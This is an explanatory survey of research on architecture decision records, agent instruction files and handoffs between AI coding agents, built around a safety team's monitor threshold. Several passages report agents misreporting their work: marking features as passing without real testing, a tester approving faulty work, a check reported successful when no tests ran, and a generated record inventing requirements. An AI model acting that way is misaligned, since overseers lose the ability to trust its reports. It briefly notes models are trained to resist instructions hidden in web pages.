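The entry for the special alarm carefully describes what the team rejected. *From Experiments to Decisions* (Cheng, 2026) examined the records of AI agents that competed to write programs with the lowest possible scores for 400 puzzles. For one puzzle, a note called one method the only legal strategy unless an agent found a genuinely new construction. A later agent tried a different method and cut the program's score from 2,360 to 2,300. In another project, a coordinating agent correctly noted that an idea had failed a novelty check before anyone built it. About 51 minutes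 later, the same agent summarized the idea as "measured and closed". Cheng recommends recording exactly what someone tested, on which version, and what would reopen the question. This advice rests on a few reconstructed cases, and Cheng has not tested whether agents do better with such records.

Record 15 contains the evaluation lead's ruling that nobody may raise the threshold without sign-off. The ruling came weeks after the change and is a separate decision, so it gets its own record. The team adds a pointer to it in the status line of record 14. The two permits for pump A on Piper Alpha lacked such a cross-reference. The discovery about the nightly job goes into the handoff note. If that discovery leads to a new threshold, the team writes a record that supersedes record 14.

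### Ten questions for a reader who was not there

Teams write ADRs mainly for themselves, but outsiders may also rely on a decision. A customer might hear that the monitor is "approved" and conclude that it catches most leaks. Brandes asks what a record must contain for readers who have only the record and the documents it cites. A record is *sufficient* if it is true and such a reader can use it to explain the decision, bound it (tell what they may rely on it for), re-derive it, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The last column applies them to record 14.

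| Question | Needed to | Does record 14 answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who was it? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes. The team thought 70 was too high. |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | explain, bound | Yes. There was one incident and no measurement. |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes |
| 4. Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | Yes |
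| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Partly. The team chose a number below both scores, but the record gives no rule for how far below. |
| 6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold? | all four | Yes |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | bound | Yes. It does not establish that 55 catches most harmful transcripts. |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | bound, challenge | Yes. The monitor must use the same model. |
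| 9. Can a reader re-derive the decision, and which parts can they not? | re-derive | No |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | challenge | No |

Brandes argues that a record that leaves any one of the ten questions unanswered will fail at least one of the four uses. The case for each question is reasonable, though Brandes acknowledges that other lists are possible. The gaps in record 14 are typical of ADRs, which have no field for the rule that settled a matter or for how to challenge it. A team that can reopen its own decisions at any meeting hardly needs these fields, but they become important when the successor works for another department or is an AI agent with no meeting to attend.

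A record can be sufficient even if the decision it describes was wrong. If the team had misread the score of 62 as 26 and recorded its reasoning truthfully, a successor could find the mistake by checking the cited output.

Brandes tested how many defects software can find in such records. Brandes invented three records in Brandes's own format and made 164 copies, each with one defect. The format's existing validator rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions between fields. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and route for challenge were all blank. Three additional checks caught the remaining defects. Brandes wrote the records, the defects and the checks, so the catch rate shows only that the checks work as designed.

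Two further records were more informative. In one, Brandes falsified the account of a disputed decision to make the decision look unanimous, and the record passed every check. Software that reads only the record cannot detect such a lie. In the other, someone had applied a rule to a case it did not cover. This record also passed, but a person could find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

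Brandes also looked at real decisions. When an online platform in the EU removes or restricts content, the law requires it to give reasons, and a public database collects the statements. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms. All 25 statements identified who had made the decision and what the restriction was, but only 7 explained what about the item had broken the rule, or 1 on a stricter reading. None included a way to challenge the decision. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

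A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. Nearly all the statements came from a single day. The statements also don't explain how to challenge a decision, but we can infer little about the platforms from this, because the law requires that information in the notice to the user and the database has no field for it. The "VIDE" entry supports the more general point that a required field can be filled in without being answered. Brandes has not yet tested whether people given a sufficient record can explain or challenge a decision better than people given an ordinary one.

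### Do teams keep decision records up?

Georg Buchgeher and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 921 projects with at least one ADR. According to the summary of their results by Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, few projects use ADRs, but the number is growing, and about half of the projects that use them have only one to five. Gupta, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, cleaned up the data for 750 of the projects and found an average of about six records per project, with fewer than 2% of projects having more than 25.

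Gupta and colleagues take the low numbers as a sign that many teams try ADRs and give up. That is plausible, because writing a record takes work now and benefits someone else later. But a small project may make only four decisions that deserve a record, and its count would look the same as that of a team that gave up after four.

Teams may also write records to justify what they have already done. Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, found that about 63% of 5,800 records started with the status "accepted" or an equivalent, and concluded that these teams had bypassed the deliberation that ADRs are meant to capture. Some probably had, but others may have debated the decision in a meeting and written the record the same afternoon, which would be good practice.

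Brandes wants the person or body that makes a decision to write the record at the time, because a reader cannot tell a late but honest account from a rationalization. One of the additional checks flags any record written more than 24 hours after the decision. The check relies on the dates in the record, which someone could falsify.

Records can also go stale. If the team chose a setting in March and later changed it in a hurry without writing a new record, the old record is still accurate history, but a successor may wrongly assume that the decision is still in force. Su and colleagues tested whether language models can find such mismatches. They collected 980 records from 109 projects, containing 1,317 decisions that were in force or proposed, and had four small open models compare each decision with the code. The models could answer that the code complied, that it did not, or that the code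 was not enough to tell.

Experts checked a sample of 305 decisions, and the four models were right on 83% to 91% of them. The most accurate model found 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. It recognized only 69% of the decisions that could not be settled from the code. Of the 92 cases in which models went wrong, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, where the answer often depends on settings and systems outside the code.

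These figures are probably too low for current models, which are far more capable than the four in the study. The experts also judged the models' answers and explanations instead of labelling the decisions blind, which may have made them more inclined to agree. With a check of this kind, the monitoring team could easily find that the settings file contained 70 while record 14 specified 55. The check could not establish from the code whether the evaluation lead had signed off, even with a better model.

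Attaching tests to decisions can also keep them current. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that stores decisions in an editable list and turns each one into a set of tests for the agent's code. In a study with 14 programmers, the tool helped programmer and agent stay in agreement about the design. A test that fails when someone changes the threshold would alert a successor who never opens the folder of records. The test would need a comment pointing to record 14, or the successor might update the test without reading the record.

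### Recovering and generating lost reasons

If nobody wrote a decision record, some of the reasons may survive elsewhere. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 63 commits (saved changes to code, each with a short message) from five large Java projects. The commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need for it and the alternatives were more often in bug reports and in the discussions where programmers review each other's changes, and no single source regularly contained everything.

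Sun and colleagues then built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to collect and summarize these fragments. It found 93% of the sentences that gave reasons, but about half the sentences it selected gave none. Twelve programmers found the summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes, though the study did not measure whether the summaries reduced mistakes. Argus also depends on somebody having written the reasons down.

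The code alone is a poorer source. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) tested whether language models could list the unstated assumptions in 180 pieces of AI-generated code, each of which contained at least two. The best open-source setup scored 0.66 out of 1 at identifying the actual decisions, on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. Even a perfect list would give a successor only the code's assumptions, without the reasons for them.

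Language models can also write the records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a focus group of 22 software practitioners and researchers, in which documenting decisions was among the most common and least controversial uses of AI. Participants also used the records as a memory for agents between sessions.

The reliability of such a record depends on what information the model had. Gupta and colleagues gave models only the title of a real ADR and asked them to write the rest, with or without the project's earlier records. Earlier records made the results more similar to what people had written, and the last three to five worked about as well as the whole history. For record 14, these inputs would include the decision to lower the threshold but not the reason for it, so a model might write a fluent paragraph about balancing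 sensitivity against reviewer workload and omit the leaked password. The study measured similarity to the human text, so its results don't establish whether the reasons were true.

A transcript of the discussion is a better basis for a generated record, but the system can still invent details. *GADR* (2026) describes a system that extracts ADRs from meeting recordings. In one record about a computer game, the system added that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, figures that nobody in the meeting had given. A successor could spend weeks meeting a requirement that never existed, so someone who took part in the decision should check a generated record while they still remember the decision.

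A successor may need to read more than the latest few records, and the work of Gupta and colleagues doesn't show otherwise. The most recent records help a model imitate the project's style and current concerns, but a restriction from March may be 20 records back by June and still apply. Teams with too many records to read would do better to find them by subject, for example through a comment next to the threshold that points to records 14 and 15.

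### Separate files or commit messages

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes to put the reasons into the commit message itself. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, permits labelled lines at the end of a message, and Lore defines a set of labels for them. The commit that lowered the threshold might have had this message:

```
Raise an alarm for leaks like the one on 12 March

Rejected: Threshold of 60 | a repeat run scored the transcript 58
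Confidence: medium
Directive: Do not restore 70 without reading the incident ticket
Not-tested: Share of harmful transcripts that score below 55
```

The message stays attached to the exact change it explains, and nobody has to maintain another file. An agent can retrieve all the messages for a file before editing it. Lore also suits the many small decisions that don't justify a separate document, such as having a function catch a wide range of errors. Stetsenko expects agents to write the messages, since they already have the reasons in their context window when they make the change. Stetsenko concedes that people may approve poor messages without reading them, and that ADRs are still better for decisions that affect many parts of a system.

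Some safety decisions, such as the evaluation lead's ruling or a decision not to deploy a model, change no code, so there is no commit to attach them to. Commit messages are also permanent, so nobody can later mark one as superseded, and a reader who finds an old message has to look through later ones to learn whether it still applies. The monitoring team could write decision records for the threshold and the ruling, and cite the records' numbers in the commit message.

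Nobody appears to have tested Lore. Stetsenko suggests a six-month comparison of two teams on the same project, one using Lore and the other ordinary commit messages. It would measure, among other things, how often agents propose approaches that someone has already rejected. With only two teams, any difference could come from the people rather than from Lore, so the trial would need repeating before it showed much.

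### Do successors do better with recorded reasons?

The most direct evidence comes from small experiments. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which 50 master's students made design decisions after the requirements had changed. Students who had the documented goals and alternatives of the earlier decisions decided more effectively than those without this documentation, but apparently no more efficiently. *An Explanation of Software Architecture Explanations* (2025) summarizes two controlled experiments with similar results, in which recorded decisions improved people's understanding of a design but did not help them finish sooner.

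The layout of the documents may matter less than their advocates assume. In *A Study of Documentation for Software Architecture*, Ernst and Robillard (2023) gave 65 people either a narrative essay or a structured document about a program and asked them questions about its architecture. The format made no significant difference to their answers, but people who had already seen the program's code answered better. The study compared two ways of presenting information, so it does not show that the reasons can be left out without harm.

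Records also leave many questions unanswered. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) describes a study by Laurent Karsenty in which engineers reused an earlier mechanical design with the help of documents explaining the reasons behind it. The documents answered 41% of the engineers' questions. Writers cannot foresee everything a successor will ask, and some of what the successor wants to know may be impossible to write down, as the computer scientist Peter Naur argued about programming.

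Evidence from working projects is thinner. Nygard reported that six to ten developers had joined projects with ADRs over about three months, and that all appreciated the context. Santana Junior and colleagues found mostly small correlations between the use of ADRs and measures of project quality, such as how quickly teams resolve problems. Neither result is strong evidence of cause and effect. The research lacks a study that follows real projects through staff changes, with and without decision records, and counts the wrong changes that successors make.

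There is good evidence that written instructions can overcome AI agents' tendency to copy existing code. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents used the desired solution and produced working code in 59 of 60 trials when the task description included a rule that specified the solution and said the rule took priority over the existing code. They succeeded in 38 trials when given only a code example of the solution, and in none when given no guidance. In real open-source projects, success rose from 0 to 117 of 120 trials when the rule was in an instruction file that the harness loads automatically.

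These experiments show that an agent will follow a clear ruling like record 15 if it sees it, at least when only coding style is at stake. Because the rules in them gave no reasons, the experiments do not show whether an agent that had read record 14 would recognize when the ruling no longer made sense and ask the evaluation lead to reconsider it.

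## How AI agents resume work from files

An agent can follow a ruling like record 15 only if it has the ruling in view, and in a new session it sees only what the harness loads and what it opens itself. Teams that run agents over many sessions therefore have to decide which files the agents keep and when the agents read and update them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes one method. The method comes from work on the web application mentioned earlier, a copy of the company's chat site, claude.ai.

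### Setting up the project

The first session has its own prompt. Instead of starting on the application, Claude prepares four things for later sessions:

- A *setup script* starts the application on a test server. Without it, every session would spend time working out how to run the application.
- A *feature list* expands the user's short request into more than 200 features that an agent can test, such as opening a new chat, typing a question and getting an answer. Every feature starts out marked as failing. The list guards against two failures: trying to build everything at once, and declaring the project finished because a good deal of it already works.
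- A *progress file* has a summary of each session's work, so that the next session need not guess what happened.
- A first *commit* in Git starts a history of changes, which lets later sessions undo bad ones.

The feature list is in JSON, a format with labelled fields that software can read. If the monitoring team used this method, one entry could be:

```
{
  "description": "Test the monitor on the 200 harmful transcripts",
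  "steps": [
    "Run the evaluation script on the harmful half",
    "Check that the output file has 200 new rows",
    "Count the transcripts that score below 55"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Later agents may change only the last field. The prompt strongly forbids deleting or rewriting entries, because that could hide missing or broken features. Anthropic also tried ordinary text files, but Claude was more likely to overwrite those improperly.

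This entry would keep a successor from mistaking the half-finished output file for a complete evaluation. The evaluation lead's sign-off fits the format less well, because an entry marked as failing looks like a task for the next agent, and no agent can give the sign-off. A team would need to record blockers separately.

### What each later session does

Each later session follows the same routine:

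1. Claude checks which folder it is in, since it may edit only the files there.
2. It reads the progress file and the recent commits.
3. It reads the feature list and chooses the most important unfinished feature.
4. It runs the setup script and tests the basics. For the chat site, this means opening a new chat, sending a message and checking that a reply arrives. If something is broken, Claude fixes it before building anything new.
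5. It builds the one feature it chose.
6. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, and only then marks it as passing.
7. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

In step 4 the successor compares the record with the actual state of the application, which the day shift at Texas City could not do with its tower. Step 6 addresses the reliability of the "passes" entries, which depends on the tests behind them. Claude often marked a feature as complete after running some tests on the code, although the feature did not work for a user. The browser tool helped a lot, but Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert windows through it, and features that used those windows tended to have more bugs.

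All of this comes from the developer, Anthropic, which describes clear improvements but gives no success rates with and without the files, so readers cannot tell how much each file contributed. Anthropic also leaves open how well the method would work outside web development, for example in scientific research.

### Compaction or a reset

These files matter most after a reset, when a fresh agent has to rely on them. Compaction, which summarizes the earlier context, is simpler, but the summary may not give clear instructions for what comes next. Resets also stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety", while compaction did not. However, a reset works only if the files contain everything the new agent needs, and each restart takes time and uses tokens.

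Anthropic also offers a milder option that clears old tool results the agent can fetch again and keeps a note that the agent made the call. This works for a file the agent can reread, but not for a result that nobody can reproduce.

With any of these methods, the harness or the model discards text before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* therefore describes a system that keeps a permanent log of the session outside the context window. The agent can retrieve any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. The agent can also recover details that a bad summary left out, but only if it checks the log, and it may have no reason to check when the missing detail is a restriction.

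### How the design changed with the models

In later posts, Anthropic removed parts of this design, starting with the resets, which had become "dead weight" with Opus 4.5. The model could apparently do without resets, but it still benefited from a written plan. In the original post, Opus 4.5 with compaction alone could not build a good web application, but it had only a one-line request to work from. In the later design, described in Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, one agent expanded the request into a full specification, a second built the application and a third tested it.

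The building and testing agents communicated through files. Before each stage, they agreed in writing on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria. Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on one task, building a program for making simple video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the player, while the harness produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison used one run of each, and the developer of the harness judged the results.

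In early runs, a separate tester found real faults but rated them as minor and approved the work. The developer had to revise the tester's prompt several times before its judgements seemed reasonable.

With the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the division into stages, and the building agent worked coherently for over two hours without it. The tester, which now ran only after the agent had finished building, still found serious gaps in a music program, including a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound. An agent that tested its own work superficially could easily have marked that feature as passing.

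The changes continued in July 2026. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the built-in instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The old instructions told Claude Code not to write planning, decision or analysis documents unless the user asked for them. Claude Code now saves notes for later sessions automatically, though the coding tests may not show whether this helps a successor.

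Anthropic removed the parts of its harness that compensated for a model's weaknesses once newer models no longer had those weaknesses. It kept the written specification and the separate tester, though the tester became unnecessary for tasks the model could do well alone. Anthropic's developer recommends removing one part at a time, because an earlier attempt to cut the harness back radically made the results worse and did not show which parts had mattered. A project that lasts several years will have to retest which parts it needs with each new model.

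### OpenAI's plans and decision logs

OpenAI reports a similar reliance on files. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team of three engineers, later seven, that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code, as well as the documentation.

The team keeps its knowledge in the *repository*, the collection of code and documents that Git tracks. Agents use short temporary plans for small changes. For complex work, they use an execution plan with a progress log and a decision log. The repository holds active and completed plans and a list of known shortcuts to fix later. A successor can therefore find the state of a task and the reasons behind it from the repository alone.

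Lopopolo argues that information an agent cannot access might as well not exist. If engineers settle a design question in a chat thread, the agent will lack that information, just as an employee who joins three months later would. The monitoring team has this problem if the evaluation lead's ruling exists only in a message.

Automated checks test whether the documents are up to date, properly structured and linked to each other. An agent also regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. When a written rule is not enough, the team turns it into an automated check and puts instructions for fixing the problem in the error message.

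Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product without the plans and logs, so the estimate is weak evidence of their value. Lopopolo also warns that the results depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that nobody yet knows whether code written entirely by agents stays coherent over years.

The team lets few checks block a change, because it finds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting slows its work too much. This practice would suit safety work badly. If the monitoring team set a wrong threshold, a real leak could get through before anyone corrected it.

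### Do instruction files help?

An *instruction file* applies to all work in a repository, unlike progress files and execution plans, which describe particular pieces of work and change as the work advances. The harness loads the instruction file at the start of every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, while Codex and many other agents read AGENTS.md. These files usually contain an overview of the repository, commands for building and testing the program, and coding conventions.

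Instruction files have been tested more rigorously than progress files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on real programming tasks, with and without an instruction file. Of these tasks, 300 came from 11 popular projects that had no instruction file, and 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents also generated instruction files for both sets.

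| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 300, popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Agent | 138, lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers | The same 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect on success. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so none of these changes in success was significant. But developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own.

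The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned a Python tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. The overviews did not help them reach the relevant code sooner.

The study has limits. Each agent attempted each task only once in each condition, all the projects used Python, which models know well, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The success rate also counts only whether the program passes its tests, so an instruction file could make agents follow a team's conventions without affecting that rate.

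*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success, in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. The study was so small that, by Khatri's calculation, it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time.

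Khatri explains the result by pointing to several runs that almost succeeded, in which the agent made a mistake in design or detail that no fact from the instruction file would have prevented. The files did change how Claude Code worked. In one project, the file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This finding is based on five tasks, Khatri noticed it only after the fact, and Codex showed no similar speedup.

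Other studies have found that instruction files can help agents. In an experiment by Lulla and colleagues on 124 code changes, an agent typically finished faster and produced less text when it had an AGENTS.md file, according to *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026). Shepard and Albrecht refined their instruction files by testing them on artificial bugs, and agents with the refined files solved more tasks. But the files that developers and agents ordinarily write have not been shown to help reliably, so a team that wants a reliable benefit should test its file.

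A single rule can also do harm. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents on small programs with a 278-word file of rules for financial and health software. Three agents did about as well as without the file. The fourth, Codex, fell from passing 99% of the hidden tests to 68%. One rule required a special key for any operation someone might retry, such as a payment, so that the program would not carry it out twice. Codex added this requirement to operations where the task did not call for it. Its code passed its own tests but failed some of the hidden tests, which were based on the task. With a neutral file of similar length, Codex passed every hidden test, so the rule is the likely cause. One person ran and scored the experiment, mostly with one run per condition.

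Advice on how long such a file should be still rests largely on opinion. Lopopolo's team first tried one large AGENTS.md, which crowded out the task and went out of date, then replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. Anthropic also recommends short files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison had validated the usual advice on length and layout. In Gloaguen and colleagues' data, length made no significant difference.

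### When the file is out of date

Instruction files easily become outdated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 74% of instruction files after adding them. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file told agents to report messages with one command when all the code used a different one. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project.

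The agents followed the stale file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute this to training. The harness presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot control them.

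Xu and Wu also added a sentence to the user's instructions, telling agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation and to report the disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%. This instruction was right in all of these projects because the documentation was always the outdated source. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the team wanted to move away from the existing code, so agents needed the opposite instruction. If someone had wrongly restored the monitor's threshold to 70, an agent following a general rule to trust the code would accept the mistake.

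A better solution is for teams to distinguish rules from descriptions in their files, as Xu and Wu suggest for training models. Code can't refute a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit", but an agent can check a description such as "We use this command for messages". Nobody has tested whether making this distinction would be enough.

Stale descriptions can also make agents do extra work without affecting the result. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated lines from real instruction files and had two models fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted. In 732 runs, the agents almost always fixed the bug whichever version they had. The line that added the most work was a test command that pointed to a folder the developers had moved. Agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs, and it raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's tool calls by about a third, or roughly two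 per run, compared with the correct command. The researchers detected no extra work from the other two lines.

The extra calls are a minor problem, but in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair ran no tests. The system often reported success anyway, because the agent had passed the output through a second command that worked. In safety work, such a check could be recorded as a passed test. None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so every later session would have had the same problem.

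### Which facts to write down

These results suggest leaving out of instruction files most facts that an agent can quickly find in the code. A list of folders did not help agents find the right folder, and agents may trust an outdated description more than the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover, and Anthropic recommends using most of the file to describe the codebase's unexpected features.

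The rule needs an exception for facts that take effort to work out. When Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted the outdated test command, Sonnet needed as many calls as it had with the wrong one, because it had to discover how to run the tests. A correct command saved work, so a team should keep such a line if a person or an automated check will notice when it stops being true.

For the monitoring team, this would mean:

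| Fact | Where to record it |
|---|---|
| The threshold is 55. | Only in the settings file, since a copy in the instruction file could go stale. |
| Why the team chose 55 | Decision record 14, with a pointer next to the number |
| Nobody may raise the threshold without the evaluation lead's sign-off. | Record 15, with a line in the instruction file and a comment next to the number |
| How to run the evaluation | The instruction file, if the command is hard to work out, with an automated check that it still works |
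| The evaluation has covered 200 of 400 transcripts. | The progress file and the feature list, which each session updates |

Of all the entries, the sign-off line least resembles anything in the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues or by Khatri. Their agents needed no permission to fix a bug, so a file warning of a missing approval could not have raised the agents' scores.

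## What controlled experiments on agent takeovers found

Gloaguen and colleagues tested files of general advice about a repository. In 2026, several other groups measured how much a successor benefits from knowing what its predecessor did and learned, and found that this information can also do harm.

### How the experiments work

In most of the experiments, researchers stop an agent partway through a task and freeze its files. They start several successors from identical copies and tell each one something different about the earlier work. One successor might get the complete trajectory, another a summary, and a third nothing. Apart from chance, any difference in the results must come from what the successors were told. Hospital studies cannot make this comparison because nobody can give two doctors the same patient in the same condition.

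*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that the comparison must include a successor that is told nothing. Without it, experimenters can't tell whether a successor that does well with a note would have done equally well without one. The paper recommends measuring partial progress as well as final success.

Takeover experiments can also measure separately how well an agent gets into a good position and how well it finishes from there. In *Reach or Solve?* (2026), one version of a model worked up to a certain point and another version finished from the same history. Further training improved both skills. The better finisher also gained more when a better-trained agent had done the first part, so a successor's results depend partly on its predecessor's work.

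### How much work a handoff saves

KC and Budathoki used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source programs. An agent solves a task if the repaired program passes tests that the agent cannot see. Each task would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. The predecessor was always Qwen, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and the researchers stopped it at up to three points:

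- after its first change to the program
- after it first saw the result of a test or similar check
- after the first change it made following a failed check

All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 stopping points. Three small open models (Qwen, Gemma and Devstral) continued the work from each stopping point with four kinds of handoff: the files alone, the raw trace, a free-form summary, or structured notes. The successors were to treat whatever they received as history to check, not as fact.

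Besides the share of tasks solved, KC and Budathoki measured effort in two ways. They counted *agent events*, meaning the model's actions and the tool outputs that came back, and the total number of tokens the model had to read. These are the results when Qwen continued Qwen's work:

| Successor received | Tasks solved | Median agent events | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
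| Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

In the last row, structured notes reduced the median number of events from 99 to 55, or by 44%, and reduced tokens by 970,000, or 60%. The number of solved tasks rose from 84 to 92 out of 181. With the notes, the successor solved 15 tasks that it failed without them, but failed 7 that it solved without them. The net gain of 8 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

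The other successors showed a similar pattern. Information about the earlier work cut median events by 20% to 59% and tokens by 42% to 63%, depending on the model and the kind of handoff. The raw trace raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. Notes raised that share significantly only for Devstral, which did worst with the files alone.

The savings do not account for the tokens used to write the notes. In *The Agent Board* (2026), a small pilot study, an agent moved up to 200 database tables, stopped, and later resumed. After 200 tables, a checklist note shortened the opening prompt from 8,308 tokens to 639. Including the tokens used to write the note, however, the total was 10,978, compared with 9,401 for rereading the whole history. A note may therefore use more tokens than it saves if one successor reads it once, but it can easily save tokens overall if it is reused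 across many sessions.

The pilot also tested what agents write without a checklist. The successor needed four facts, including a setting that the predecessor had discovered partway through. When the agent decided what to include, it sometimes left out a fact that nobody could recover later, more often when the history was longer. *The Agent Board* concludes that the software should specify what a note must contain, much as I-PASS does for doctors.

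### Why the gap was widest after a failed test

In KC and Budathoki's experiment, successors with only the files had the most trouble at the third stopping point, after a failed check. Qwen's median was 122 events at that point, compared with 101 after the first edit and 93 after the first test result. The raw trace also helped most at the third point, raising the share of tasks solved by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral, compared with 1.3 and 10.7 after the first edit. Only 31 runs got this far, so these gains amount to four and six tasks. Gemma solved two fewer tasks with summary notes than without notes.

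This is probably because the predecessor learns something from a failed test that its files don't contain. After one edit, most of what the predecessor has done is visible in the code. After a failed test and a second edit, it also knows what it tested, what went wrong, and why it changed the code again, but a successor sees only the latest version. Similarly, someone who inherits the monitoring team's threshold of 55 sees the number but not why the team chose it.

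Much of the benefit came from successors leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 stopping points, the predecessor had already solved the task, but the successor did not know this. Devstral broke 14 of these working repairs when it had only the files and one when it had summary notes. It solved 17 more tasks with summary notes than with only the files, and 13 of those were repairs it no longer broke.

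Notes also failed in ways that a better form might prevent. In one task, the structured notes didn't make clear whether the predecessor's tests had passed, and the successor failed, though it succeeded with the raw trace and with the summary. In another, the successor solved the task only with the structured notes, because they identified the fault, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its partial repair. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust the predecessor's interpretation too much and continue with an unproductive approach.

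### When a stronger model takes over

KC and Budathoki's experiment used models of similar size. Users of coding agents often start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it struggles, or let a strong model do the difficult part and a cheap one finish. For *The Handoff Tax*, AWS researchers tested switches in both directions with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and seven stopping points, totaling 58,000 runs.

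The successor always inherited the predecessor's edits. It also had the full trajectory, a summary by the predecessor, a summary it wrote itself from the trajectory, or none of these. In the last case, it learned only that another agent had worked on the task and that any changes were still in the files.

To compare the results, the researchers calculated how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered:

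Quality recovery = 100 × (handoff − weaker alone) / (stronger alone − weaker alone)

Each term is the percentage of tasks solved. A result of 0 means the handoff did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 means it did as well as the stronger model alone. For example, Luna alone solved 58.7% of the tasks and Sol alone solved 83.7%. When Sol took over Luna's edits without the trajectory, it solved 79.7%, so the handoff recovered (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 21 / 25, or 84% of the gap.

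| Quality recovery | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker to stronger** | | |
| Full trajectory | 47% | 36% |
| Summary by predecessor | 60% | 40% |
| Summary by successor | 49% | 40% |
| Edits only | 64% | 84% |
| **Stronger to weaker** | | |
| Full trajectory | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by predecessor | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by successor | 42% | 75% |
| Edits only | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model that took over with the weaker model's full trajectory recovered less than half of the gap between the two models. Dropping the trajectory raised the share of tasks solved by 3 percentage points for Claude and 12 for GPT. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, dropping the trajectory lowered the share by about 5 points for Claude and 6 for GPT. The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences exclude zero.

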